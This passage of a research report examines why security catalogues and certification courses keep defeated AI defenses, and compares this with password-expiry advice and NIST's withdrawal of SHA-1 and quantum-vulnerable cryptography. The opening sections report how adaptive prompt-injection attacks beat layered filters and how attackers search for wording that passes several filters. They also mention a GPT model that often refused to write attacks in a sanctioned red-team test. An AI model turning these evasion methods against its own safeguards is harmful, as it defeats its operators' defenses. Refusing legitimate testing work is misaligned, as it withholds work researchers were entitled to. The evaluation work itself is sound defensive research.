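| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

An attacker who never saw the model's replies beat the layered defense on 41 of 100 sampled requests to Qwen, compared with 48 for an attacker who could read them. Most of the gain therefore came from making more attempts, and a company can't prevent that part by making refusals less informative.

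In the same table, however, every defense left the attacker worse off than no defense did. The self-reminder, which costs almost nothing to run, cut adaptive success on Llama by about two thirds. It had scored about the same as Spotlighting on the fixed test, but adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting nearly twice as often. A company that relies on fixed tests can therefore choose the worse of two defenses.

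Automated attacks have limits too. In the *MetaPI* tests, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write the attacks. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once against Llama with the same defense. Attackers may have to start again for each target, but this is a small obstacle because each one takes four minutes.

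Monitoring is still the strongest part of Eykholt and colleagues' argument, but it may work less well for text. Their monitor relied on successive pictures being nearly identical, while a language model can completely reword an attack each time. An attacker can also practise an injection on their own account with the same product before targeting anyone else.

On balance, a filter that attackers have beaten is still worth keeping if it is inexpensive to run, blocks little legitimate work and doesn't lead anyone to relax other defenses. It becomes dangerous when a company sees a 0% attack success rate in a static test and decides it can safely give its assistant access to the payment system.

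### Three filters that each stop 90%

Courses often recommend layers of defense, and the usual argument is arithmetical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule: if layers fail independently, multiply their miss rates. Suppose a company has three filters and each stops 90% of attacks. The first lets through 10%, the second lets through 10% of those, and the third lets through 10% of what remains:

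0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Everything depends on the word "independently". If all three filters miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing and 10% get through. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which attacks pass both:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when their failures are independent (ρ = 0), 5.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1.

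The failures of real filters can be quite strongly correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested controls that decide whether an assistant's proposed action should go ahead, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Combining one judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The judge missed 10.5% and the rules missed 13.4%, but both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. A second layer that works differently from the first is therefore likely to add more protection than another layer of the same kind.

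Bayoumi and colleagues found something similar on Qwen, where adding the self-reminder to Spotlighting lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding the check on the answer lowered it to 9.7%. Spotlighting and the self-reminder both depend on the model following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the check runs in a fresh context that contains only the answer.

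None of these calculations accounts for an attacker who chooses inputs with the filters in mind. Yang's test had no such attacker, and Yang warns companies not to rely on the result against one. The original 90% applies only to a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker can use others. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed report that a filter that looks for improbable strings of words blocked every prompt ending in a well-known nonsense suffix but, at the same setting, blocked none of 100 prompts that an automated search had written in fluent English.

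An attacker facing all three filters can look for one text that passes them all, for instance by finding wording that passes the first and revising it until it passes the others too. If the attacker finds such a text, it gets through every time. But if changes that help a text pass one filter make it fail another, there may be no text that passes all three and still does what the attacker wants, and the combination could be stronger than multiplication suggests. The company can't determine which situation it is in from the three separate 90% figures, so it has to attack the combined system.

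Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defenses around an older open model, both separately and together. Whenever the measurements were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through the combined system than expected from the separate results. Nearly all of the protection came from a single guard model, which cut the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six defenses made no clear difference. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the main attack's search budget. The defenses' mistakes on harmless prompts also added up, so the combined system wrongly refused 83% of these prompts, compared with an estimate of 60% from the separate measurements.

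Even if the filters are independent, 0.1% is only the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Someone who can make 1,000 different attempts at those odds has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rate limit or an alarm after repeated failures may therefore protect this company more than a fourth filter would.

### What a course could truthfully say

A course could say that prompt firewalls and guardrails stop many known and careless attacks, but that a persistent attacker gets past most of the published firewalls and guardrails that researchers have tested. It could recommend templates as a low-effort addition that helps some models much more than others, and sometimes hardly helps at all. CompTIA could teach both points without removing a control from its list.

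Least privilege deserves a more prominent place than the end of that list. A course could teach students to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to decide in advance what a fooled model should be unable to do. Strict limits on actions are better supported by evidence than filters, though researchers have not yet tested the limits as hard. Students should also learn that these limits make an assistant less useful and don't stop a chatbot from writing something harmful.

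CompTIA's objective 2.2 already includes "Guardrail testing and validation", which is a natural place to explain what a success rate means. An instructor could show students that when PIGuard was tested on Gemini-2.5 Pro, the stock attack succeeded 0% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 71% of the time, then ask which figure a vendor would be more likely to advertise.

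## Why do standards and syllabi keep a defense after it has been defeated?

The best-supported explanation is that writers take defenses from older texts, and very little in the process of writing a catalogue or course prompts anyone to remove them. Slow revision explains less than one might expect, because every document that lists defensive distillation and carries a publication date came out after the attack that broke it. Other explanations, such as exam formats or the wish to keep selling old textbooks, are plausible but mostly conjecture.

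### Slow revision and the dates

Slow revision can only explain why a text keeps a defeated defense if the text predates the defeat and hasn't been updated since. For defensive distillation, that means a text written before July 2016, when Carlini and Wagner published their first attack on it.

| Text that lists defensive distillation | Date | Time since the attack | New or revised |
|---|---|---|---|
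| ETSI's survey, first edition | March 2021 | 4 years 8 months | New |
| AI CERTs' course curriculum | 2024 | About 8 years | New |
| ETSI's survey, reissued | July 2024 | 8 years | Revised |
| MITRE's model-hardening entry | July 2026 | 10 years | Revised |

Two of these texts were new. Editors were revising the other two and kept the defense in both, and MITRE's editors spelled out its name. OWASP's volunteers can edit their online catalogue at any time, so a long revision cycle doesn't explain their entries either.

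The length of the cycle still matters, because it helps determine how long a mistake lasts once it is in.

### How an exam is built and how long it lasts

Exam development starts with a job task analysis, a workshop in which practitioners identify what people in the job do. According to CompTIA's *Exam Development, Launch, and Retirement* (2024), these practitioners turn the tasks into exam objectives, and the company surveys the wider industry to confirm them. Psychometricians, specialists in testing, analyse the replies. Practitioners spend a week writing questions and review each one for accuracy. Volunteers sit a trial version, the company drops questions that perform badly, and a panel helps set the pass mark. The process takes about 5,000 hours and 30 to 45 experts. Microsoft's *About exam development* describes a similar sequence, in which one group of experts identifies the critical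 tasks and a second group's evaluation becomes the exam blueprint.

CompTIA releases a new version of each exam about every three years and keeps the old one available for at least six months afterwards. Someone who passes on the old version's last day holds a valid certificate for at least three more years. A certificate based on mistaken objectives could therefore still be valid six and a half years after the exam's launch. But more than six years passed between Carlini and Wagner's attack and AI CERTs' new course, long enough for two such revisions.

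This process is better suited to finding out what practitioners do than to finding out whether it works. The main safeguard is the accuracy review, but a reviewer would need to know the research on attacks to catch a defeated defense.

A trial version of the exam might even make things worse. Test designers generally prefer questions that strong candidates get right more often than weak ones. Suppose the official answer to a question is that defensive distillation hardens a classifier. Candidates who had worked hardest at a course that teaches this would choose that answer, so the question would look like a good one. The few who had read Carlini and Wagner would be marked wrong. There is no evidence that such a question exists, but test designers could not detect it from the statistics alone.

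Outsiders can't easily expose a wrong exam answer either. CompTIA's candidates sign an agreement not to reveal the test's contents, so an expert who spots a wrong answer can't publish it, although the survey after the exam may offer a private way to complain. The exam objectives are more open to correction, because researchers can read the drafts that CompTIA posts after the job task analysis and updates before launch.

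AI CERTs has published much less about its method. In its exam blueprint, AI CERTs (2024) thanks contributors including corporate trainers, technical writers and academics who can supply "cutting-edge research findings". The blueprint describes no job task analysis and no schedule for revising the exam. If academics reviewed the lessons on adversarial attacks, either they missed the problem or the published lesson descriptions leave out their warnings.

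### What it takes to change an ISO or ETSI document

ISO and IEC, its partner for electrical technology, give each document a "stability date", the date until which users can expect the text to stay the same. ISO/IEC (2026) allows a date at most five years away for the first edition of a standard or technical report. Before that date, the responsible committee reviews the document and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, and a committee can confirm a document any number of times. A technical report could therefore stand unchanged for 17 years with only one review.

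The committee can also revise or withdraw a document before its stability date, so these limits are the longest permitted delays, not the usual ones. One type of document, the ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification, does expire. This faster format for urgent needs can last six years at most, then lapses automatically unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

Changing a full international standard requires broad agreement. At the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies vote on a draft, the committee must respond to every comment and try to resolve every negative vote. If two or more participating bodies dispute the chair's decision about what to do next, the draft goes to a meeting. The final draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating bodies that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If the only voters are 30 participating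 bodies, eight negative votes backed by technical reasons are enough to stop it. Nobody can make technical changes after this vote, so a committee that learns of a new attack then has to wait until the next review to address it.

These rules could delay the correction of a future standard on robustness, but they don't explain the entries on distillation. According to OWASP, ISO/IEC standards do not yet cover that defense. A technical report, the format closest to ETSI's survey, needs only a simple majority. But ISO/IEC do not allow technical reports to contain requirements or recommendations, so a committee could report that researchers had broken a defense but could not advise readers to avoid it.

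ETSI has its own procedures, but its survey is a good test of whether faster revision would help. The reissue came three years and four months after the first edition, well inside ISO's five-year limit, and the editors kept the same 96 references. An ETSI industry group wrote the original and a technical committee produced the new edition, so the editors may have been transferring the text to its new owner more than reviewing it. The notice at the front asks readers to report errors to the committee's support staff, but most people consult a survey because they don't already know the subject, so they are unlikely to recognise the problem.

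### Copying from older texts

AI CERTs' lesson gives a favorable description of defensive distillation, although it was written in 2024, when specialists had regarded the defense as broken for years. Slow revision does not fit that date, but copying does. The description probably comes from the original paper or a text derived from it. This is an inference, because the curriculum cites no source for the lesson, and nobody can say which text the writers used.

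RooCloud's lesson shows a clearer sign of being written second-hand. It confuses Papernot and colleagues' method with ordinary distillation, a mistake someone could easily make working from a short summary but would be unlikely to make working from the paper itself.

ETSI's editors copied differently, by carrying over wording from an earlier edition. For more detail on attacks, the 2024 edition refers readers to six surveys published between 2018 and 2020, which it still calls "state-of-the-art". The report's original writers evidently knew about the attacks on distillation and masking, because its references include papers that describe them, but they worded the point mildly and the editors kept that wording.

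Research on retracted papers suggests how easily a defeated defense can stay in standards and syllabi. Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction, even though it is the strongest warning a journal can attach to a paper. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, a 2021 study of biomedical research, Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

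Nobody has retracted the paper on defensive distillation, and nobody should, because Papernot and colleagues honestly reported how their defense performed against the attacks they tried. Its readers therefore see no warning and have to find the attack papers themselves, so one might expect even fewer of them to mention the defeat than the 5.4% who mentioned a retraction. But Carlini and Wagner's papers are among the best known in the field, while many retraction notices are obscure. The comparison shows that authors often miss or ignore even a formal warning, but we can't use it to estimate how many course writers had heard of the attacks.

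### Lists that grow

When MITRE, ETSI and AI CERTs revised their material, all three added to it and none dropped a defeated defense, though three cases are a small sample.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) offers a logical reason for this pattern. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because the attack may not have come yet. This makes it impossible to refute the claim that everyone needs some measure X, since that would require showing that a system without X is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that doesn't refute the claim that such a password is unsafe, since somebody might guess it tomorrow. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures to a list, but no observation can justify removing one.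 According to Herley, observation can't refute the softer claim that a measure improves security either.

Defensive distillation doesn't fit this argument perfectly. Papernot and colleagues claimed that it stopped particular attacks on particular sets of images, a claim that experiments can test, and Carlini and Wagner showed that it failed against better attacks. Herley accepts that attacks can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient. Researchers can also compare a defended model with an undefended one under the same attack, which is a fairer test than waiting fifteen years to see whether someone guesses a password.

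Catalogue editors usually make vaguer claims than researchers do. No experiment could refute MITRE's statement that hardening "may include" distillation. ETSI's "less effective" is almost as hard to refute, because there may always be some attacker whom the defense would stop. Editors would have a clear reason to act on a precise claim, such as "this reduces the attack success rate to 0.5%", once someone raised the rate to 100%, but they have no obvious moment to delete a vague claim because it never clearly becomes false.

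Course developers also have a reason to add material rather than remove it. CompTIA explains in *Exam Development* that a separate group of experts writes its training materials, and that it evaluates them "to ensure coverage of the published exam objectives". This check would catch a missing topic, but not a lesson that covers the topic with a technique that fails. CompTIA may well check accuracy too, but it mentions only coverage.

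Defeated defenses probably also persist partly because no one is responsible for withdrawing them. ISO/IEC committees are responsible for whole documents, not for individual techniques within them, and a conference that accepts a defense has no routine for announcing later that it failed. But having an owner is not enough, since MITRE completely controls its own entry and its editors still recommended distillation by name.

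Lists of defenses can also drop the ones that have been defeated. Vassilev and colleagues built their section for NIST around the defenses that had survived attacks and left distillation out. They specialize in attacks on machine learning, which suggests that who revises a list matters more than how often it is revised.

### Eight years of advice against changing passwords

Compulsory password expiry shows how long an outdated practice can last after official bodies have dropped it. Many companies used to make employees choose a new password every 90 days or so, on the theory that a stolen one would soon stop working. Researchers found that people tend to change the old password only slightly, so an attacker can often guess the new one. Many thieves also use a stolen password before it expires. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study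 in which half of the compromised credentials were in use within twelve hours.

In 2017, NIST said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending them at the start of 2020. In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned NIST's advice into a prohibition: organisations that follow the guidelines "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". They must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. According to NIST (2025), this revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

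Gerlitz and colleagues measured how companies in Germany responded. They used survey data from 2019, just before the BSI changed its advice, and ran three further surveys up to January 2023. When asked to describe their password rules, 72.2% of 54 participants mentioned expiry in 2019, and 35% of 80 did in 2023. The 2023 figure rose to 45% when participants were asked directly, because some had left expiry out of their descriptions. The 2019 figure is probably too low for the same reason. Use of expiry fell substantially, but close to half of the companies still had it three years after the BSI's change and more than five years after NIST's.

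A quarter of the companies surveyed in late 2020 did not know about the change, even though Gerlitz and colleagues had recruited participants through the BSI's own newsletter. The researchers reasoned that new advice should reach industry within three years, because companies can use the BSI's guidance to obtain an ISO 27001 security certificate, which lasts three years with yearly audits.

Thirty-six participants in the 2023 survey explained why their companies still used expiry. Seventeen said it improved security. Five cited official requirements, four their chief executive or internal policy, and three their customers. Four said they had no other method in place. One participant said their company was already getting rid of expiry, but "the auditor still has to be convinced".

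The answers suggest that belief in an old practice can matter more than neglect. The same may be true of defensive distillation. The idea sounds sensible, the original results were impressive, and someone who has never run the later attacks has no experience that contradicts them. A course writer who believes in the defense will keep it no matter how often the course is revised.

Conflicting outside requirements also keep old practices in use. Some participants in 2023 still had to satisfy the payment card industry's security standard or government rules on classified data. If one body requires a measure and another only advises against it, a company can avoid trouble with both auditors by keeping it, but not if the second body prohibits it. This may be a practical advantage of NIST's change from "should not" to "shall not", though it is too early to measure the effect.

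There is less evidence about what people teach than about what companies do. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (September 2024), Hickford told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed it recommended expiry. He asked it to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", which does not appear with the prohibition in the final text. In *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (January 2025), Ruhr University Bochum (RUB) complained that media outlets still promoted an annual password-changing day. The first is one man's experience and the second concerns the press, so neither shows how long certification courses kept the old rule.

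The comparison is imperfect because password expiry still has some use, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of a defeated defense. It can stop an attacker who tries an exact password from an old leak, and the BSI still allows companies to consider it if they can't detect compromised accounts. In the 2023 survey, 25 of the 66 participants who answered a question about technical checks for compromise had none, so some of the 45% may have been following the BSI's advice.

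The lesson on defensive distillation will probably last longer than the password expiry rule did, because fewer people run into the mistake. Password expiry annoys every employee several times a year, so somebody is always pressing to abolish it. The lesson takes a student perhaps an hour, and few graduates will ever deploy the technique and find out that it fails.

### Explanations with less evidence behind them

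Companies sometimes keep an old measure because they lack a replacement, as the password survey shows. Gerlitz and colleagues also point to HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which spread quickly after a new service began giving website owners the necessary certificates free. But the lack of a replacement doesn't explain courses on image classifiers well, because randomised smoothing had been available since 2019 and AI CERTs could have taught it instead of distillation. It is more believable that course providers have too few replacements rather than none. Only three classes of defense have held up well, and a module with three lessons may look thin beside a competitor's module with six.

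Exam questions might also reward candidates for recognizing the names of techniques. AI CERTs uses mainly multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. CompTIA's objective on responding to attacks on AI systems lists 21 attacks and eight controls, which would be easy to turn into matching exercises. Examiners can mark a name right or wrong more easily than an answer like "it depends on the attacker." Yet they could just as easily use a multiple-choice question to ask which defense fails against an adaptive attacker, and CompTIA's exam also includes practical tasks. Since the questions are secret, we can't tell whether the format has kept any defeated defense in a syllabus.

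The commercial explanation rests mostly on one sentence. CompTIA says it may update its exams under the existing objectives, then assures candidates that "all related exam preparation materials will still be valid". This probably means only that the list of topics won't change, so nobody needs to buy a new book. But the promise could discourage corrections. If a textbook taught that a defense worked and CompTIA changed the official answer to say that it failed, the book would still cover the right topic, but a candidate who trusted it would lose a mark and might reasonably question whether the book was still valid.

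CompTIA has given no sign of holding back a correction for this reason, and companies can also profit from change. Publishers sell new books when CompTIA replaces an exam, and a training company could advertise that its course teaches which defenses have failed and its rivals' courses don't.

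## How does cryptography withdraw a broken algorithm?

Cryptographers withdraw an algorithm one use at a time, usually on dates that a standards body announces years ahead. In the United States, NIST lists which algorithms federal agencies may use, for which purposes and until what date. Testing laboratories, government buyers and browser makers then reject products that still use withdrawn algorithms. The process is slow. SHA-1, which once protected most secure websites, will be fully retired almost 26 years after the first serious attack on it.

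### A status for each use

NIST keeps most of these dates in Special Publication 800-131A. Barker and Roginsky wrote the first edition, *Transitions* (2011), which NIST revised in 2015 and 2019. The 2019 edition, Barker and Roginsky's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, uses four statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Approved for the stated use |
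| Deprecated | Still permitted, but the user accepts some risk |
| Legacy use | Permitted only for data that someone has already protected, such as decrypting an old file or checking an old signature |
| Disallowed | No longer permitted for the stated use |

An algorithm can have different statuses for different uses. For example, ECB, a way of using the AES cipher, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and reveal patterns in the data. In a 2024 draft revision, NIST proposed to disallow ECB for encrypting secrets but allow it as legacy use for decryption, according to SafeLogic's *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*. Banning decryption too would stop people from reading their old files without making those files safer. ECB would also stay acceptable in some applications that don't need secrecy.

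NIST also marks its own outdated documents. The 2015 edition now opens with a sheet that gives the withdrawal date, 21 March 2019, and the name of its replacement. Someone who finds an old copy on NIST's site sees the warning first, unlike readers of the original paper on defensive distillation.

### Strength in bits

An algorithm has n bits of security strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work. RSA, a widely used method for signatures and for agreeing on secret keys, has about 112 bits of strength with a 2,048-bit key. P-256, a popular choice in elliptic-curve cryptography, has about 128 bits. Because strength depends on the best known attack, a paper describing a faster attack can immediately lower an algorithm's strength.

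The withdrawal of SHA-1 shows how cryptography retires a broken algorithm. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. When people sign a contract digitally, they sign its fingerprint. An attacker who can make a collision, meaning two contracts with the same fingerprint, can get someone to sign one and then attach the signature to the other.

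Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, not 2¹⁶⁰, because the attacker can compare every fingerprint with every other. A set of 2⁸⁰ fingerprints contains about 2¹⁵⁹ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching. SHA-1 therefore started with 80 bits of strength against collisions. In February 2005, the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed fewer than 2⁶⁹ operations:

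2⁸⁰ / 2⁶⁹ = 2¹¹ = 2,048

The attack had cut SHA-1's collision resistance by 11 bits, but it was still too expensive for anyone to carry out. It also didn't help an attacker match an existing file's fingerprint, which still took about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. NIST could therefore treat new SHA-1 signatures as unsafe while letting people check old ones.

A number like this also gives NIST a reason to withdraw an algorithm at a particular time. Since 2014, NIST has required at least 112 bits of security for most new uses, so it has to withdraw an algorithm that falls below that threshold. The editors of AI security catalogues have no such threshold for deciding when a "less effective" defense has become ineffective.

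### Who enforces a status

NIST writes its list for federal agencies and cannot make anyone else follow it. Most of the list's influence comes from product testing, purchasing, internet standards and browsers.

A standard called FIPS 140 governs the testing of cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt, sign and manage keys. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory, which checks, among other things, that the module gives the right outputs for test inputs and uses approved algorithms in its approved mode. NIST and its Canadian partner review the results before issuing a certificate. NIST regards data protected by an unvalidated module as unprotected. When NIST disallows an algorithm, it can move the certificates of affected modules to a "historical" list. Agencies shouldn't buy those modules for new systems, though they may keep existing ones after weighing the risk.

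The laboratories work from a list that specialists update when attacks improve, and don't look for new attacks on the algorithms themselves. The auditors who accredit a certification body likewise don't test the defenses in its syllabus, but they have no such list.

Government buyers can enforce a change before a product enters service. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use algorithms that resist quantum computers, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which sets the rules for those systems, warns that a poor choice at purchase could mean replacing the hardware, because some devices check signatures on their own basic software with an algorithm that is hard to change later.

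The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, marks a prohibition with "MUST NOT" in capitals. In December 2021 it said that programs using TLS 1.2, a protocol for secure connections, must not use SHA-1 for the signatures that set up a connection. The rule doesn't cover the protocol's use of SHA-1 to detect tampering with messages, which doesn't depend on collisions being hard to find. The IETF can't punish a programmer who ignores the rule, but other software may refuse to connect to theirs.

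Browser makers can enforce a withdrawal fastest. A secure website presents a certificate, a file signed by a certification authority to vouch for the site's identity. If the browser rejects the signature, visitors see a full-page warning, and many will leave. A browser update can therefore make a commercial website change its cryptography, which NIST can't do.

### Review and replacement

NIST's Crypto Publication Review Board aims to examine each cryptography publication at least every five years. The board asks the public for comments, proposes to keep, revise or withdraw the publication, and takes comments on the proposal before NIST decides. In 2022 the board reviewed the standard that contains SHA-1, and NIST decided to remove the algorithm from it.

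NIST's approach works better than ETSI's reissue of its survey because NIST's staff expect algorithms to fail. When NIST announced the 2024 draft of SP 800-131A, it described its guidance as planning for changes caused by "algorithm breaks or the availability of more powerful computing techniques". The schedule alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 2019 and 2024 versions are more than five years apart and the later one appeared as a draft.

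A withdrawal date only helps if companies can replace the algorithm in time. In a 2025 white paper, NIST gave advice on "crypto agility", the ability to change algorithms without interrupting service. Programmers can keep the cryptography in a separate library, so that an application can request a signature without depending on how the library makes it. Protocol designers can give each algorithm an identifier, so that two computers can select one they both support. Hardware makers need to leave room for algorithms with larger keys, and NSA tells organisations to ensure their systems have enough memory and processing power for future updates. Companies also need an inventory of where they use each algorithm so that they can find and replace it.

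If two computers can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker who interferes may be able to push them towards the weakest one that both still accept. This is called a downgrade attack. Adding a stronger algorithm therefore doesn't fully protect users until somebody switches the weak one off.

### SHA-1 from first attack to retirement

In August 2004, NIST said it would phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because faster computers would eventually make its 80-bit security too weak. The 2005 attack made the phase-out more urgent, and in March 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use its replacements after 2010.

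Barker and Roginsky's 2011 edition of SP 800-131A pushed that deadline back, deprecating new SHA-1 signatures from 2011 through 2013 and disallowing them after that. Agencies could still check old signatures as legacy use, and SHA-1 remained acceptable for several purposes that don't depend on collision resistance.

None of this bound ordinary websites. In November 2013, Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates at the start of 2017, and that certification authorities in its programme would have to stop issuing them a year earlier. Google announced its own plan in September 2014. Chrome first showed weaker security symbols for some sites whose SHA-1 certificates had distant expiry dates, which gave their owners a visible reason to replace them early. From late January 2017, it rejected all publicly trusted SHA-1 certificates.

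On 23 February 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The work took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 calculations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than brute force. That was still equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single graphics card. Firefox finished switching off SHA-1 certificates the next day. Microsoft had postponed its deadline, and its browsers began blocking these certificates on 9 May.

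| Date | Step | Years since previous step | Years since attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu announce their attack | | 0 |
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to move signatures off SHA-1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| January 2011 | NIST deprecates new SHA-1 signatures | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| End of 2013 | NIST's permission for new SHA-1 signatures ends | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| January 2016 | Certification authorities stop issuing SHA-1 website certificates | 2.0 | 10.9 |
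| January 2017 | Chrome rejects SHA-1 website certificates | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| February 2017 | Researchers publish a collision | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| December 2022 | NIST announces full retirement | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| End of 2030 | Retirement takes effect | 8.0 | 25.9 |

NIST banned new SHA-1 signatures more than three years before the first public collision, and Chrome's ban came about four weeks before it. Both bans may still have been too late, because an intelligence agency with enough computers could have found a collision earlier and kept it secret. The public collision only shows that SHA-1 signatures were forgeable by that date.

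The last eight years mostly concern uses that the 2005 attack didn't threaten and equipment that is hard to replace. In 2020, two researchers reported a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses a different beginning for each of the two files. It cost about $75,000 in rented computing time. NIST still gave vendors until 31 December 2030 to remove SHA-1. After that, federal agencies may not buy modules that use it. The draft revision of SP 800-131A by Barker and Roginsky (2024) includes the retirement schedule.

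### Withdrawing RSA before anyone can break it

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are due to be withdrawn before anyone has a practical attack. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems both depend on. Nobody has built such a computer, but if somebody did, longer keys would give little lasting protection.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers. The report, NIST IR 8547, became final on 27 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate these algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, and the five years between are meant to help lower-risk systems and older technology. NIST published three replacement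 standards in August 2024, so users have more than eleven years to switch before it disallows the old algorithms.

NIST acts this early because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cryptography takes y years, and attackers will have a quantum computer in z years. Some data will be exposed if

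x + y > z

EconoTimes reports NIST's estimate that adopting the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years. If adoption takes 10 years and the data must stay secret for another 10, work has to start 20 years before a quantum computer can break the old algorithms. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft and others have warned that such a computer could appear within five years. If they are right, an organisation that needs ten years to adopt the new algorithms is already late.

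The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines. Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, requires "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Keys probably come first because an attacker can store an encrypted message and read it later, while forging a signature in 2040 doesn't undo a check made in 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and Coker both say the 2030 deadline applies only to these systems. *Feds* reports that the full migration still has until 2035, although Otto says the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

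NIST changed the timetable during the almost two years between the draft and the final report. The 2024 draft deprecated algorithms with 112 bits of strength after 2030 but left stronger ones acceptable until their ban after 2035, as a table in *NIST's Roadmap* shows. Moody (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (the heading gets the report's number wrong), invited comments through a public mailing list. A subscriber, Mike Gardiner, replied that it seemed "odd" for an algorithm to go from acceptable to disallowed within months, and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Gardiner's comment may not have been the reason for the change, but anyone could make the argument in public before NIST settled the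 dates.

Early withdrawal is also risky because it moves everyone to algorithms that cryptographers have studied for less time. NIST therefore allows hybrids that combine an old algorithm with a new one. *Roadmap to Quantum Transition* (gHale, 2026) compares this to putting two padlocks on a door. A properly built hybrid for agreeing on keys stays secure as long as one of its algorithms remains unbroken, but it takes more computation and gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

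### What AI-found attacks changed in 2026

AI systems began finding mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that same year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the company's Mythos Preview model. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), one recovers the secret key of HAWK-256, a small test version of a signature scheme that NIST was considering, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The other makes an attack on a shortened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster, though still impractical. Neither attack affected a system in use, so NIST had no reason to withdraw an approved algorithm because of them.

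On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three companion papers supported the security of this family of algorithms. Anthropic said the work still made it "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run, which is an argument for hybrid schemes and for systems whose algorithms people can replace.

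Two days later, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, and told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move. In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin note that the NSA didn't change the new standards in its guidance or say that any older algorithm is broken. They also say it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published work.

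The next day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use P-256. Website owners had 102 days' notice, compared with more than two years for SHA-1. Chrome will drop these keys almost four years before NIST's deprecation begins and almost nine years before its ban.

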